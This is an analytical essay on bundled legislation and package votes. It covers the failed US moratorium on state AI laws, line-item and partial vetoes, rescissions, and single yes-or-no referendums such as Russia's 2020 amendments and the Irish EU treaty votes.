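In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's main budget bill by 215 to 214. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters said differing state rules would make it harder for American companies to compete with China. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. Her switch would have defeated the bill, although leaders might then have dropped the clause or found another vote.

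The Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the clause so that states would have to pause their AI rules to get a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure, Roll Call reported. The Byrd rule probably explains the change, because a condition on federal money affects the budget more clearly than a ban does.

Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, then negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican who opposed it. They agreed to shorten it to five years and to exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours later. She complained that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and digital replicas while the states had acted. Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell proposed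 an amendment to strike the moratorium, and the Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025.

### What the 99 to 1 vote shows

The 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium included some who had supported it, such as Cruz. Once Blackburn abandoned the compromise, its remaining supporters could expect to lose, and they had little reason to go on record against state laws protecting children and consumers.

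Public positions before the vote suggest a much closer contest. Andrews reports that four Republicans, including Blackburn, had opposed the moratorium from the start. With all 47 members of the Democratic caucus, they would have had 51 votes to remove it. If Blackburn had kept to the compromise and nobody else had changed sides, the vote would have been tied at 50, and the amendment would have failed unless the vice-president voted for it. Other Republicans may have had private doubts, so true opposition could have been anywhere from a bare majority to nearly the whole chamber.

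The vote shows that the moratorium could not survive by itself, at least in that form and after that much publicity. It also gives some evidence that the clause was a rider. If the clause had been part of a bargain that held the budget bill together, the other parties to the bargain should have defended it, and removing it should have endangered the rest of the bill. Instead, the Senate passed the remaining bill later that day by 51 to 50, with the vice-president breaking the tie. The Cruz–Blackburn agreement was a compromise over the contents of the moratorium, not an exchange for other parts of the budget.

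### A second vehicle and a possible trade

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to put a similar clause in the defence bill. Trump supported the idea but said Congress could also pass a separate bill. The Democratic senator Brian Schatz called the clause "a poison pill", and the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee also had reservations, according to The Daily Signal.

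The leaders gave up on the moratorium in early December despite intense pressure from the White House, according to PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025). In MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, a group that campaigned against the clause credits a coalition that included parents, state lawmakers, unions and faith leaders. Krutz's results suggest that publicity also hurt the leaders' chances, because prominent proposals are much less likely to be attached to larger bills, and the moratorium was far better known by November than it had been in May. The defence bill's importance may also have made the leaders less willing to include the moratorium, because they did not want to lose the whole bill over one clause.

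In June 2026 the White House openly offered to trade federal online safety laws for a three-year block on state AI regulation (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). The package under negotiation included the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which concerns digital replicas of people. Blackburn, who led the work on the text, had complained a year earlier about the lack of such federal laws, and the package offered her some of them. This time, the ban on state laws was therefore part of a logroll. Free-speech groups objected to the package.

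A bipartisan group in the House took a narrower approach. Its draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years but not laws on their use. It combined this with federal safety duties for the largest developers. The two lead sponsors later put forward the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting state laws stand if they protect people more than the federal rules do.

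As of 29 November 2026, Congress had passed no law broadly overriding state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In December 2025, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states continued to pass new ones. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which will probably make a broad ban on state AI laws harder to pass. Sponsors have asked for less since the ban failed to pass as part of a larger bill, although the election and the states' resistance may also explain the change.

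### AI clauses in the defence bills

The defence bill for the 2026 fiscal year did carry nearly two dozen other AI clauses, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. One created a committee to prepare the Defense Department for advanced AI, and another required a standard way to assess the department's AI models. A voter or legislator could easily see these as part of defence policy.

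The defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year, debated in 2026, attracted proposals less closely connected to defence. In July the Senate's package of agreed amendments was due to include three bills on exports to China and other rivals, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The bills would restrict sales of advanced AI chips, press allies to limit sales of chipmaking equipment, and require companies to track chips abroad. A House committee had already approved versions of all three with support from both parties, so their sponsors may have needed the defence bill more for its place in the timetable than for its popularity. Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Congress was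 still weighing stricter chip controls on 3 December 2026.

### Splitting the vote or banning the package

A rule adopted in 2017 lets the Speaker of Canada's House of Commons divide the vote on a government bill if the bill changes several laws and either has no common element or links unrelated matters. The Speaker can group the clauses by theme and hold a separate vote on each group, but the House still holds a single debate. The rule does not apply to a bill that mainly implements the budget and contains only measures that the government announced with the budget.

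Before 2017 the opposition had to find other ways to force a split. In 1982 it stayed away from a vote on an energy bill, and the bells calling members to vote rang for about two weeks until the government agreed to divide the bill. The new rule is less disruptive, but a government with a disciplined majority can win every separate vote. The main benefit then is that each member has to take a public position on each group of clauses.

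The One Subject at a Time Act, which members of the US Congress have introduced repeatedly without success, would go much further. It would limit each bill to one subject and require the title to describe it. If a title covered unrelated subjects, the whole law would be void. If only a clause fell outside the subject in the title, that clause alone would be void. People harmed by a law that broke the rule could sue. Federal judges would face the same disputes as state judges over what counts as one subject. The chip bills, for example, could count as defence, foreign policy or trade. Congress could also exempt a later bill from the act by saying so in that bill, because an ordinary law cannot bind later ones.

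The main objection to both remedies is that a package may be the only way to pass its parts. A Senate committee once approved 90 separate public lands bills, but Senator Tom Coburn blocked them all by objecting to passing them without debate, according to the Wilson Center's *Omnibus Public Lands Bill Completes Long, Winding Journey*. Debating each bill separately would have taken far more time than the Senate had. The committee's chairman, Jeff Bingaman, combined all 90 into an omnibus bill, which became law in 2009. A strict single-subject rule might have let one senator defeat dozens of bills with majority support. But Coburn objected partly to the bills' combined cost, which nobody would examine if the Senate passed them one at a time without debate.

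Budget cuts raise a similar problem. James Jones, a former chairman of the House Budget Committee, told a reporter in 1982 that Congress would not have cut spending without a package. Each cut hurts a group that will fight to reverse it, and members may accept a loss for their own districts only if others accept losses too.

A less drastic remedy is to keep large bills but guarantee a vote on striking out any clause that enough members challenge. The moratorium's removal shows that members can strike out a clause without destroying the rest of a bill. This remedy would also come close to Gilbert's test for riders, although members could still break a deal by voting to strike out their partners' side. Canada's rule reduces that risk by having members vote on whole groups of clauses, but only if the Speaker keeps both sides of a deal in the same group.

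## Does a line-item veto improve the result?

Most American governors have a *line-item veto*, which lets them strike individual items from a spending bill and sign the rest into law. President Reagan asked Congress for the same power in 1987, to remove "those items that would never survive on their own". The same argument is made for clause-by-clause voting, in which a majority rather than one official decides on each clause.

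### What governors can strike

As of 1985, forty-three governors had some kind of item veto, according to *The Line Item Veto and Public Sector Budgets* (Holtz-Eakin, 1988). The basic form lets a governor delete a whole item, such as $2 million for a bridge. Ten governors could also reduce the amount, for example to $1 million. Fourteen could strike out wording, such as a condition that the bridge must have a cycle lane, and leave the money. Legislatures can override these vetoes, but in most states that takes two thirds of the members.

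Wisconsin's governor has the broadest line-item veto. According to Newsday, Wisconsin is the only state where a governor can strike words, numbers and punctuation from a spending bill to give it a new meaning.

### How a veto breaks a bargain

Suppose coastal legislators want a harbour and inland legislators want a road. Each project is worth 7 to the group that wants it and -3 to the other. Neither can pass without both groups' votes, so the legislators put both projects into the budget. The governor, who depends on coastal voters, then strikes out the road.

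| | Coastal group | Inland group |
|---|---|---|
| Both projects | +4 | +4 |
| Governor strikes the road | +7 | −3 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

The inland group has helped pay for a harbour and got nothing in return. It can ask for an override, but the vote would be on the road alone, and the coastal group is better off without the road. Next year the inland group will expect the same treatment and refuse to vote for the harbour. Both groups then end at 0, so the veto eventually hurts even the governor's allies.

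The groups could try to protect their deal by passing the road first and waiting for the governor to sign it, or by writing both projects into a single item that the governor must accept or reject whole. If the governor wants a stadium that would cost each group 1, they could also add it to the budget in return for a promise not to veto the road. Each group still gains 3, and the governor gets a stadium without vetoing anything.

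Vetoing a rider has a better result, because the governor can remove the unwanted clause and keep the rest of the bill. Fox and Polborn (2022) compare these good and bad effects in *Veto Institutions, Hostage-taking, and Tacit Cooperation*. In their model, one party controls the legislature and the other the governorship. One project benefits both parties equally. Each party also has a good project of its own, which helps it more than it hurts the other party, and a bad project, which helps it less than it hurts the other party.

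In the table below, a good project brings its own party a gain of 7 and the other party a loss of 3, while a bad project brings its own party a gain of 2 and the other party a loss of 8. Each cell lists the gain of the legislature's party first and the gain of the governor's party second.

| Value of the shared project to each party | Ordinary veto | Line-item veto | Alternating veto |
|---|---|---|---|
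| 12 | 21 and 1 | 12 and 12 | 16 and 16 |
| 2 | 6 and 6 | 2 and 2 | 6 and 6 |

When the shared project is worth 12, the legislature can attach both of its own projects. They leave the governor's party 11 worse off, so the governor would still sign the whole bill. An item veto lets the governor strike both, which raises the combined gain from 22 to 24. When the shared project is worth only 2, the governor would veto a bill that added even the legislature's good project, so the legislature has to offer a trade of the two good projects. An item veto prevents that trade because the governor would keep the project that benefits the governor's party and strike the other, and the combined gain falls from 12 to 4. On these numbers, the item veto improves the result for must-pass bills but worsens it when an ordinary veto is a credible threat.

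Fox and Polborn propose an *alternating* item veto to get both benefits. After the governor strikes items, the bill returns to the legislature, which can strike more, and the two take turns until one accepts what is left. If the governor struck the legislature's good project, the legislature would strike the governor's, so neither side strikes the other's. Fox and Polborn know of no government that uses this procedure. Colombia, Panama and Paraguay have something close to it, in which the rest of a partly vetoed bill takes effect only if the legislature approves it. The legislature can therefore protect a trade by threatening to reject the rest of the bill, unless it needs the rest too much to do so.

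### Looking for the effect in state budgets

The economists John Carter and David Schap doubted that the item veto would matter much. In the theoretical model in their 1990 article, *Line-Item Veto, Where Is Thy Sting?*, the veto changed the outcome only in certain settings. Brown (2012), in *The Item Veto's Sting*, accepts that result but finds that those settings may be common.

Brown simulated 100,000 negotiations for each number of issues in a bill, with random positions for the governor, the legislature and the status quo. With one issue, an item veto makes no difference. With two, it helped the governor in 50.5 per cent of cases, and with three in 75.3 per cent. On average, an item veto over two issues increased the governor's gain from bargaining by 38.4 per cent and reduced the legislature's by 21.7 per cent. The results were similar when Brown used estimated positions of real members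 of Congress. This is evidence about the item veto's effect on power but not on waste, because Brown treats the legislature as a single actor, which has no internal bargains for a veto to break.

The item veto has had much less effect on real budgets. Holtz-Eakin studied 48 states from 1966 to 1983 and first compared their average budgets over the whole period. States with an item veto did not spend consistently less. In the simplest comparison, the only clear difference was that they spent about a fifth more on capital projects such as roads and buildings.

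Holtz-Eakin then looked at how each state's budget changed as control of its government changed. The item veto mattered most when the opposing party controlled both chambers but the governor's party had enough seats to block an override. The table shows the estimated effect in that situation, in 1972 dollars per resident.

| | Democratic governor | Republican governor |
|---|---|---|
| Current spending | −22.11 | −0.60 |
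| Capital spending | +0.75 | −10.68 |
| Grants to local governments | +13.16 | +5.13 |
| Tax revenue | +7.49 | +15.59 |
| Other revenue | −11.38 | −5.39 |
| Deficit | −4.31 | −16.35 |

Democratic governors cut current spending by about a tenth, but grants to local governments rose by more than half that amount. Under Republican governors the deficit fell mainly because taxes rose. Some of these estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The comparison also rests on few cases, because nearly every governor who faced an opposing legislature had an item veto. Holtz-Eakin's averages imply that only 30 of the 864 yearly observations were of such governors without an item veto.

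Later work has not found a stronger effect. *Politics, partisanship and the power to veto* (2018) used more detailed budget data, accounted for the same political circumstances and found "very weak influence, if any". Governors can also use the power to make government larger, as the title of Douglas's article *Maintaining Higher Taxes and Spending More With the Line-Item Veto* (2017) indicates.

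There are several ways to reconcile these findings with Brown's simulations. Legislators may leave out items that they expect the governor to strike, so the veto can affect the budget without being used. In most states, the single-subject rule may also limit how much the veto can change. States also chose whether to adopt the veto, and *Endogenous Budget Institutions And Political Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) examines why they adopted it. If worried taxpayers both demand the veto and hold down spending, a simple comparison will make the veto appear to cause savings that would have happened anyway.

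Fox and Polborn suggest that an item veto can increase spending. The veto makes one-off trades impossible, so two parties that expect to alternate in power have more to lose if their cooperation breaks down. They may therefore maintain a long-running understanding to fund each other's projects, and spending could stay high even though the governor could cut it.

### The president's short-lived item veto

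Supporters of a presidential item veto, such as the libertarian Cato Institute, called it an essential tool for removing waste. The Line Item Veto Act of 1996 let the president sign a whole bill and then cancel particular spending items or narrow tax breaks within five days. Congress could pass a new bill to restore them, but the president could veto that bill. As Brookings pointed out, the president would therefore win with the support of just over a third of either chamber. But Congress could exempt a spending bill from the act by adding one sentence to it.

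President Clinton used the power in 1997 to cancel, among other things, a tax break that helped farmers' cooperatives buy food-processing plants, and a clause that would have let New York keep disputed federal health money. Those who lost out sued, and in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998) the Supreme Court struck down the act by 6 to 3. The US Constitution requires both chambers to pass the same text, which the president must then sign or return. The majority held that cancelling part of a law after signing it amounted to repealing that part without a vote of Congress, and left a shortened law that neither chamber had passed.

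The dissenters saw little difference between cancelling an item and declining to spend money that Congress had made optional, which presidents had long done. Their comparison is reasonable for spending, but it leaves out the effect on bargains between legislators. Legislators who agree to optional spending know that the president might not spend the money, but those who trade votes for a firm promise of money do not expect to lose it five days later. The ruling did not affect governors, whose power comes from state constitutions.

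### Wisconsin's 400-year veto

In 2023 Wisconsin's Republican legislature passed a budget that raised the limit on school districts' revenue by $325 per pupil in each of the next two years. The text applied to "the 2023–24 school year and the 2024–25 school year". Governor Tony Evers, a Democrat, struck out the words and digits between "2023–24" and the final "25", so the law applied from 2023 to 2425. If nobody changes it, 402 annual increases will raise the limit by about $130,000 per pupil.

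Two taxpayers sued, arguing that 402 years could not be a "part" of two years. In *Lemieux v. Evers* (2025), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the veto by 4 to 3. Under the court's earlier decisions, a governor may strike text from a spending bill if what remains is a complete and workable law on a related subject. Voters had banned governors from striking letters to make new words and from joining parts of different sentences, but the ban did not mention digits. The majority also held that the rule that the result must be smaller applied only when a governor writes in a new amount of money.

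Justice Brian Hagedorn objected in dissent that the legislature had never proposed or voted on the new law, which raised the limit for four centuries. An ordinary item veto raises a milder form of this problem, because legislators did vote for a bill that contained the harbour, even though no majority would have passed the harbour without the road.

The Office of Governor Tony Evers' *Brief of Respondent* (2024) describes the veto as removing an end date. This description has some merit, because Evers had originally proposed larger increases that would continue with inflation after the first two years. But the legislature had considered that proposal and removed the later increases. Some members may have accepted $325 a year only because it would stop in 2025. For them, the amount and the end date would have been as inseparable as the childcare programme and its tax.

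The veto also changed the status quo. Evers had needed the legislature's agreement to continue the increases after 2025, but now the legislature needs the governor's agreement, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, to stop them. The state senate voted to override the veto, but the assembly never voted on it.

The majority pointed out that legislators could protect themselves by keeping policies out of spending bills. They had already done so with a literacy bill. Later in the same term, the court ruled against Evers for partly vetoing that bill because it did not itself appropriate any money, according to the State Democracy Research Initiative at the University of Wisconsin. But legislators who separate a policy from its funding can no longer secure both in one vote.

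In November 2026, 51 per cent of Wisconsin voters approved an amendment that stops governors from using the partial veto to create or raise taxes or fees (Redman 2026, *Wisconsin voters pass two of three constitutional amendments*). Other creative vetoes remain possible. Scott Walker, a former governor and a Republican, once used the partial veto to turn a one-year pause on certain school referendums into a 1,000-year pause. The amendment would probably not prevent a repeat, because the pause was neither a tax nor a fee.

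### Cancelling money after the deal

Congress can also take back money it has already approved, which is called *rescission*. Under a 1974 law, the president proposes a list of cuts and may withhold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session. If Congress does not agree within that time, the president must release the money.

Unlike an item veto, a rescission needs a majority in both chambers, but it can still break a bargain. A spending bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the majority party has to fund some of the minority's priorities. A rescission bill needs only a simple majority there, so the same party can later cancel that funding without the minority's votes.

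In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $9 billion in spending at President Trump's request, mostly foreign aid, along with $1.1 billion for public broadcasting. The Senate vote was 51 to 48. Democrats argued that they had no reason to negotiate over spending if Republicans could cancel the Democrats' share afterwards. Republicans replied that the cuts were a tiny part of the budget, that Congress had approved them under a procedure half a century old, and that no legislature promises never to reconsider its spending. Both arguments are sound, because each cancelled item did lose a majority vote, as defenders of clause-by-clause voting would want, but only after the minority had given its side of the bargain.

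Trump went further in August with a "pocket rescission" of $4.9 billion in foreign aid. He sent the request so late that the money would expire on 30 September, before the 45 days ran out, whether or not Congress agreed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, considers this tactic illegal. The administration argued that the 1974 law sets no deadline for a request. In late September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while a lawsuit continued, and the money expired a few days later.

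A pocket rescission is much closer to an item veto, because the president needs no vote. It also affected the next negotiation. The government shut down on 1 October 2025 after Congress failed to agree on spending for the 2026 financial year, and one of the Democrats' demands was a limit on such cancellations. Like the inland legislators, they wanted their side of a deal protected before they voted for it.

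### Less waste or more executive power?

Total spending doesn't show whether item vetoes reduce waste. If a governor vetoes funding for a useless road and spends the money on an equally useless stadium, total spending and waste both stay the same. If the governor vetoes funding for a valuable road, total spending falls but the state is worse off.

A better study would have independent analysts estimate each item's costs and benefits before the governor acts, without knowing who sponsored it. If governors mainly use the veto to remove waste, they should strike poor projects from both parties' districts and leave good ones alone. If they mainly use it for partisan ends, the sponsor's party should predict a veto better than the project's value does. Surveys of state budget officers in the 1980s, which Holtz-Eakin cites, suggest partisan use, but they record officials' impressions, not the value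 of what governors struck.

Researchers would also have to look for projects that never reached the governor. They could compare legislators' early requests, the governor's own proposals and the final budget to see whose projects disappear when the governor has an item veto and whose replace them. Holtz-Eakin suggests counting the lines in each budget, since legislators who fear the veto have reason to combine several projects in one line. Fewer lines would show that legislators were protecting something, though what they protected could be a fair bargain or a wasteful one.

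Wisconsin may soon offer a useful comparison. Democrats will control the governorship and both chambers from January 2027, according to Focal News' *Wisconsin Elections Commission to Certify Nov. 3 Results, Ushering in Democratic Trifecta* (2026). A governor who uses the partial veto to cut waste should still find plenty to strike in a budget written by allies. If the vetoes nearly stop, that would suggest they were used mainly against the other party, unless the new legislature has learned to leave out whatever the governor would remove.

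## Treaties and constitutions put to one yes-or-no vote

Voters who decide on a constitution or a treaty usually get a single yes-or-no question about a text that may run to hundreds of articles. They can't strike one clause and keep the rest, as a governor with an item veto can do with a budget. If they vote no, the old rules stay in force, so what they will accept depends partly on how bad those rules are.

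### What a proposer can get away with

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled yes-or-no votes on local budgets. An agenda setter, such as a school superintendent, makes one proposal, which voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, the law determines what happens. The setter wants to spend as much as possible, perhaps because they sincerely believe in the service.

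Suppose spending can range from 0 to 100, the status quo is 20, and the median voter wants 50. Each voter prefers whichever option is closer to their own ideal. The status quo is 30 away from the median voter's ideal, so that voter will accept anything between 20 and 80, as will everyone who wants more. The setter proposes 79 and wins. A majority would prefer 50 to 79, but only the setter can put a proposal on the ballot.

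The setter could get almost 100 if the status quo were 0 and almost 60 if it were 40, but voters would reject any increase if it were 50 or more. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because a "no" vote would then no longer close the schools. They also imagine a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can spend on the new one, and if the old one is bad enough, voters approve a bridge that they all consider too expensive.

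A change in Oregon's school budget rules later provided a test. Before 1987, many districts would have had little or nothing to spend if voters rejected their budgets. From 1987 to 1990, they could still spend at least as much as the previous year. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative.

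By the same logic, a must-pass bill can include more unwanted clauses when a shutdown would do more harm. A setter who can't rely on a bad status quo to win votes can add popular clauses instead. Suppose the deciding voter gains 6 from a reform and loses 4 from each unwanted clause. That voter will support the reform with one unwanted clause but not with two, unless the setter also adds a pension guarantee worth 3 to that voter.

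Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, later wrote that the model imposes "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The 1978 version assumes that everyone votes, that the setter knows what they want, and that there is only one vote. Dropping the last assumption can make the setter even stronger. Suppose three voters have 30 each, and a setter can propose one new division after another and keep whatever is left over:

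| Proposal | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Setter | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | |
| First | 31 | 31 | 0 | 28 | 1 and 2 |
| Second | 32 | 0 | 1 | 57 | 1 and 3 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 2 | 87 | 2 and 3 |

These voters are short-sighted, but Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that looking ahead would not protect them. In their model, the setter always gets its favorite outcome, whatever the starting point. The result requires that, from any other outcome, there is a change that both the setter and some majority prefer. That condition holds when people divide money, but not when they choose a single spending level, where no majority wants to go above 50. Splitting a decision into several votes therefore protects voters only if the setter can't rewrite each proposal after seeing the previous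 result.

### Russia's 2020 amendments

Before the 2020 amendments, Russia's constitution barred President Vladimir Putin from running again in 2024. If voters had rejected the amendments, that constitution would have stayed in force. They had little reason to fear that outcome, so the package relied on popular clauses to win their support.

The 2020 package of amendments to the Russian constitution grew in three rounds, according to Zotééva (2020) in *From the Russian Constitution to Putin's Constitution*. The first dealt mostly with the powers of the branches of government, and the second with family, religion and patriotism. The third disregarded Putin's earlier terms, allowing him to remain president until 2036. The January draft did not include this "reset", which appeared only in March (Birmontiene 2020, *2020 Amendments to the Russian Constitution*).

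Russia's final amending law revised 41 articles and added five, about 200 changes by the usual count. Russia had previously kept its amendments separate. In 2008 parliament passed two at the same time as separate laws, even though each affected only two articles, according to Marusiak's *Four Procedures to Review the Constitution of Russia* (2020). The constitution did not require a popular vote, but the amending law created one specially, outside the rules for referendums, with one question for the whole package.

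Officially, 77.92 per cent voted for the package of Russian constitutional amendments and 21.27 per cent against, on a turnout of 68 per cent (Interfax's *CEC confirms results of vote on constitutional amendments* (2020)). The election monitor Golos received about 2,100 reports of possible violations, according to the BBC's *Putin strongly backed in controversial Russian reform vote*. Zotééva writes that most independent observers thought the procedure made it impossible to judge public opinion from the result.

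Polls on the individual clauses are therefore especially useful. A state pollster asked about the first draft in January, and TASS reported the results in *Poll indicates Russians consider Putin’s constitutional amendments vital*. The independent Levada Center asked in March about the law with the reset included. Its *Constitutional Amendments* (2020) covers a late June poll about the reset itself.

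| Question | Month | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Raise pensions and benefits regularly with inflation | January | 91% |
| Set the minimum wage at subsistence level or above | January | 90% |
| Limit presidents to two terms in total, not just two in a row | January | 66% |
| Put the constitution above international treaties | January | 63% |
| Let the lower house appoint the prime minister and cabinet | January | 61% |
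| The law, including the reset | March | 48% |
| The reset | June | 52% |

The reset was less popular than any clause in the January poll, but 52 per cent of people approved of it and 44 per cent disapproved. These polls therefore do not show that the package carried a clause that most Russians opposed. Only one in ten of the people who had voted yes or planned to do so disapproved of the reset. If all of them had switched to no, support for the package among people who had made up their minds would have fallen from about 70 to 63 per cent.

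However, these opinions formed during a one-sided campaign. Marusiak (2020), in *The art of constitutional seduction. The 2020 case of Russia*, argues that clauses on subjects such as God, animals and pensions were meant to hide the reset. According to Riddle's *Where Was the People’s Will in Russia’s Referendum*, social guarantees made up about a tenth of the package but filled the material on state media. The law professor Sergei Belov agrees that official publicity played down the political changes, but adds that anyone interested could easily find out about them (*2020 Constitutional Amendments in Russia*). Some people may also have been reluctant to tell a stranger on the telephone that they disapproved of a clause about the president.

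An experiment gives better evidence of what the popular clauses did. In *The Value of Values for Autocrats*, Hale used a survey of Russians after the vote and found that the clauses on traditional morality won the package substantial new support, mainly from social conservatives who did not support Putin politically. *Conservative Values and Term Limits*, which appears to be the registered plan for this experiment, describes reminding one group of the marriage clause, another of pensions and a third of the term-limit reset, while a fourth gets no reminder. Each group is then asked how they would vote on the same package now.

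Hale's finding is compatible with the Levada polls. The morality clauses could have widened the margin without changing the outcome. The margin mattered because parliament had already adopted the changes and Putin wanted the vote to make them legitimate. The government also gave up very little by including the marriage clause, since Russia's family code already defined marriage as a union between a man and a woman. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a clause that changes nothing attracts no votes, but real voters may value the symbol or not know what the law already says.

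Some people who noticed the popular clauses still did not plan to vote yes. In a spring 2020 survey of young Russians reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2020), more than half named the social guarantees as the most important amendment, and 13 per cent named the political changes. Only 15 per cent planned to vote yes, although a third were undecided.

The lack of a rival proposal also helped the government. Yabloko, a liberal opposition party, commissioned a Levada poll that offered Yabloko's own amendments as an alternative. Putin's package got 25 per cent and Yabloko's 28. The party had an interest in that result and the gap is small, but even a near tie would have been very different from the official result of 78 to 21.

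### How long texts collect opponents

A package vote can also defeat clauses that most people want. Suppose a draft constitution has four disputed clauses, and a different 15 per cent of voters object to each one strongly enough to reject the whole text. Each clause has 85 per cent support, but the draft fails by 60 per cent to 40. Kadane gave a similar explanation for the defeat of five American state constitutions in the 1960s.

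The risk of defeat grows with the number of disputed clauses. If each one turns 5 per cent of voters against the draft, independently of the others, a draft with 13 such clauses has 51 per cent support and a fourteenth defeats it. If the same 5 per cent object to all 14, the draft passes with 95 per cent. A draft can therefore survive many clauses that offend the same small group, but is likely to fail if many clauses each offend a different group.

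| Vote | Package | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, June 2001 | Treaty of Nice | 46% |
| Ireland, October 2002 | Treaty of Nice, with changes to the Irish amendment | 63% |
| Spain, February 2005 | European Constitutional Treaty | 77% |
| France, May 2005 | the same treaty | 45% |
| Netherlands, June 2005 | the same treaty | 38% |
| Luxembourg, July 2005 | the same treaty | 57% |
| Ireland, June 2008 | Treaty of Lisbon | 47% |
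| Ireland, October 2009 | Treaty of Lisbon, with guarantees | 67% |
| Russia, July 2020 | about 200 amendments | 78% |
| Chile, September 2022 | full draft constitution | 38% |
| Chile, December 2023 | second full draft | 44% |
| Guinea, September 2025 | full draft constitution | 89% |

In 2020, 78 per cent of voters in Chile voted for a new constitution. An elected convention dominated by the left wrote the first draft, whose 388 articles recognised a "plurinational" state, replaced the Senate and established a right to abortion. Voters rejected it, and then rejected a second draft written by a council dominated by the right. The right had campaigned against the first draft and the left against the second. The constitution inherited from the military dictatorship stayed in force because its critics could not agree on a replacement.

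The fallback was also less bad than it looked. Before the 2022 vote, Congress had made the existing constitution easier to amend, and many opponents of the draft promised another attempt at a new one. Voters who wanted change could therefore reject this draft without giving up on change, which weakened the setter, as the safety net had in Oregon. Nobody can tell from the results alone which clauses would have passed separately.

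The European Constitutional Treaty was meant to replace the European Union's existing treaties with one text. After the French and Dutch votes, surveys for the European Commission asked no voters for their reasons. In France, 31 per cent mentioned the threat to jobs, and 19 per cent thought the treaty too favourable to free markets. In the Netherlands, 32 per cent cited a lack of information, the most common answer, and 19 per cent feared a loss of national sovereignty. A treaty with more European social policy might have pleased some of the French opponents, but it would have given the Dutch voters who feared a loss of sovereignty another reason to vote no.

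Few of these answers concern a clause that the governments could have put to a separate vote. Many of the economic provisions that French critics disliked were already in force under earlier treaties and stayed in force after the "no". So a clause that changes little can reduce support for a package, just as the Russian marriage clause seems to have increased it. European governments later moved most of the treaty's content into the Treaty of Lisbon, which the French and Dutch parliaments approved without another referendum.

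### Asking the Irish again

Ireland voted twice on each of two European Union treaties, Nice and Lisbon. Other countries had already agreed to the texts, so the Irish government alone could not remove the parts voters disliked. Before the second vote on Nice, it obtained a declaration on Irish neutrality and changed the constitutional amendment to keep Ireland out of any common European defence. Before the second vote on Lisbon, it obtained guarantees on neutrality, taxation and abortion, and a promise that every country would keep its own member of the European Commission.

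The two reversals came about differently. About 530,000 people voted against Nice each time, but the number in favour doubled from 453,000 to 906,000 as turnout rose. Votes against Lisbon fell from 862,000 to 595,000, which suggests that many people changed their minds or stayed at home. The guarantees may have persuaded some of them. But the financial crisis had also struck Ireland between the two Lisbon votes. The treaty was the same, but the fallback in Romer and Rosenthal's model, here a future on the margins of the European Union, probably looked much worse in 2009 than in 2008.

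Critics said the government would keep asking until it got the answer it wanted. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, examine how an agenda setter can exploit a series of elections. A government that can ask again risks less with an ambitious first proposal, because a defeat delays the reform rather than ending it. However, a second vote also lets the government find out which clauses lost it support and respond to those objections without abandoning the rest. The second vote helps or harms voters depending on whether the government makes real concessions or waits until they are tired or frightened.

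### Rules against mixed questions

Switzerland votes on constitutional changes more often than any other country and limits what each one may contain. Under its rule of *unity of subject matter*, the parts of a partial revision must be intrinsically connected. Parliament can invalidate a citizens' initiative that breaks this rule, but it has rarely done so. In 1995 it invalidated an initiative that would have cut military spending and used part of the savings for social security. Many American judges would have allowed that initiative, because they usually treat a tax and the spending it pays for as one subject.

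The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, recommends a similar rule. Under its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022), a question must not combine provisions that have no intrinsic link, because voters may favour one and oppose another. An impartial body may divide a question that breaks the rule. The code is not binding.

The code's stated reason, like Maine's criterion, would justify separating even a programme from the tax that funds it. Its phrase "intrinsic link" is closer to the idea of non-separable preferences, but the code doesn't specify whether lawyers or voters decide what is linked.

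It also makes a large exception for the total revision of a text, such as a new constitution, and counts a revision of several chapters as total. Drafters could therefore escape the rule by revising more of the text. The Venice Commission replies that a total revision often has to go through a more complicated procedure.

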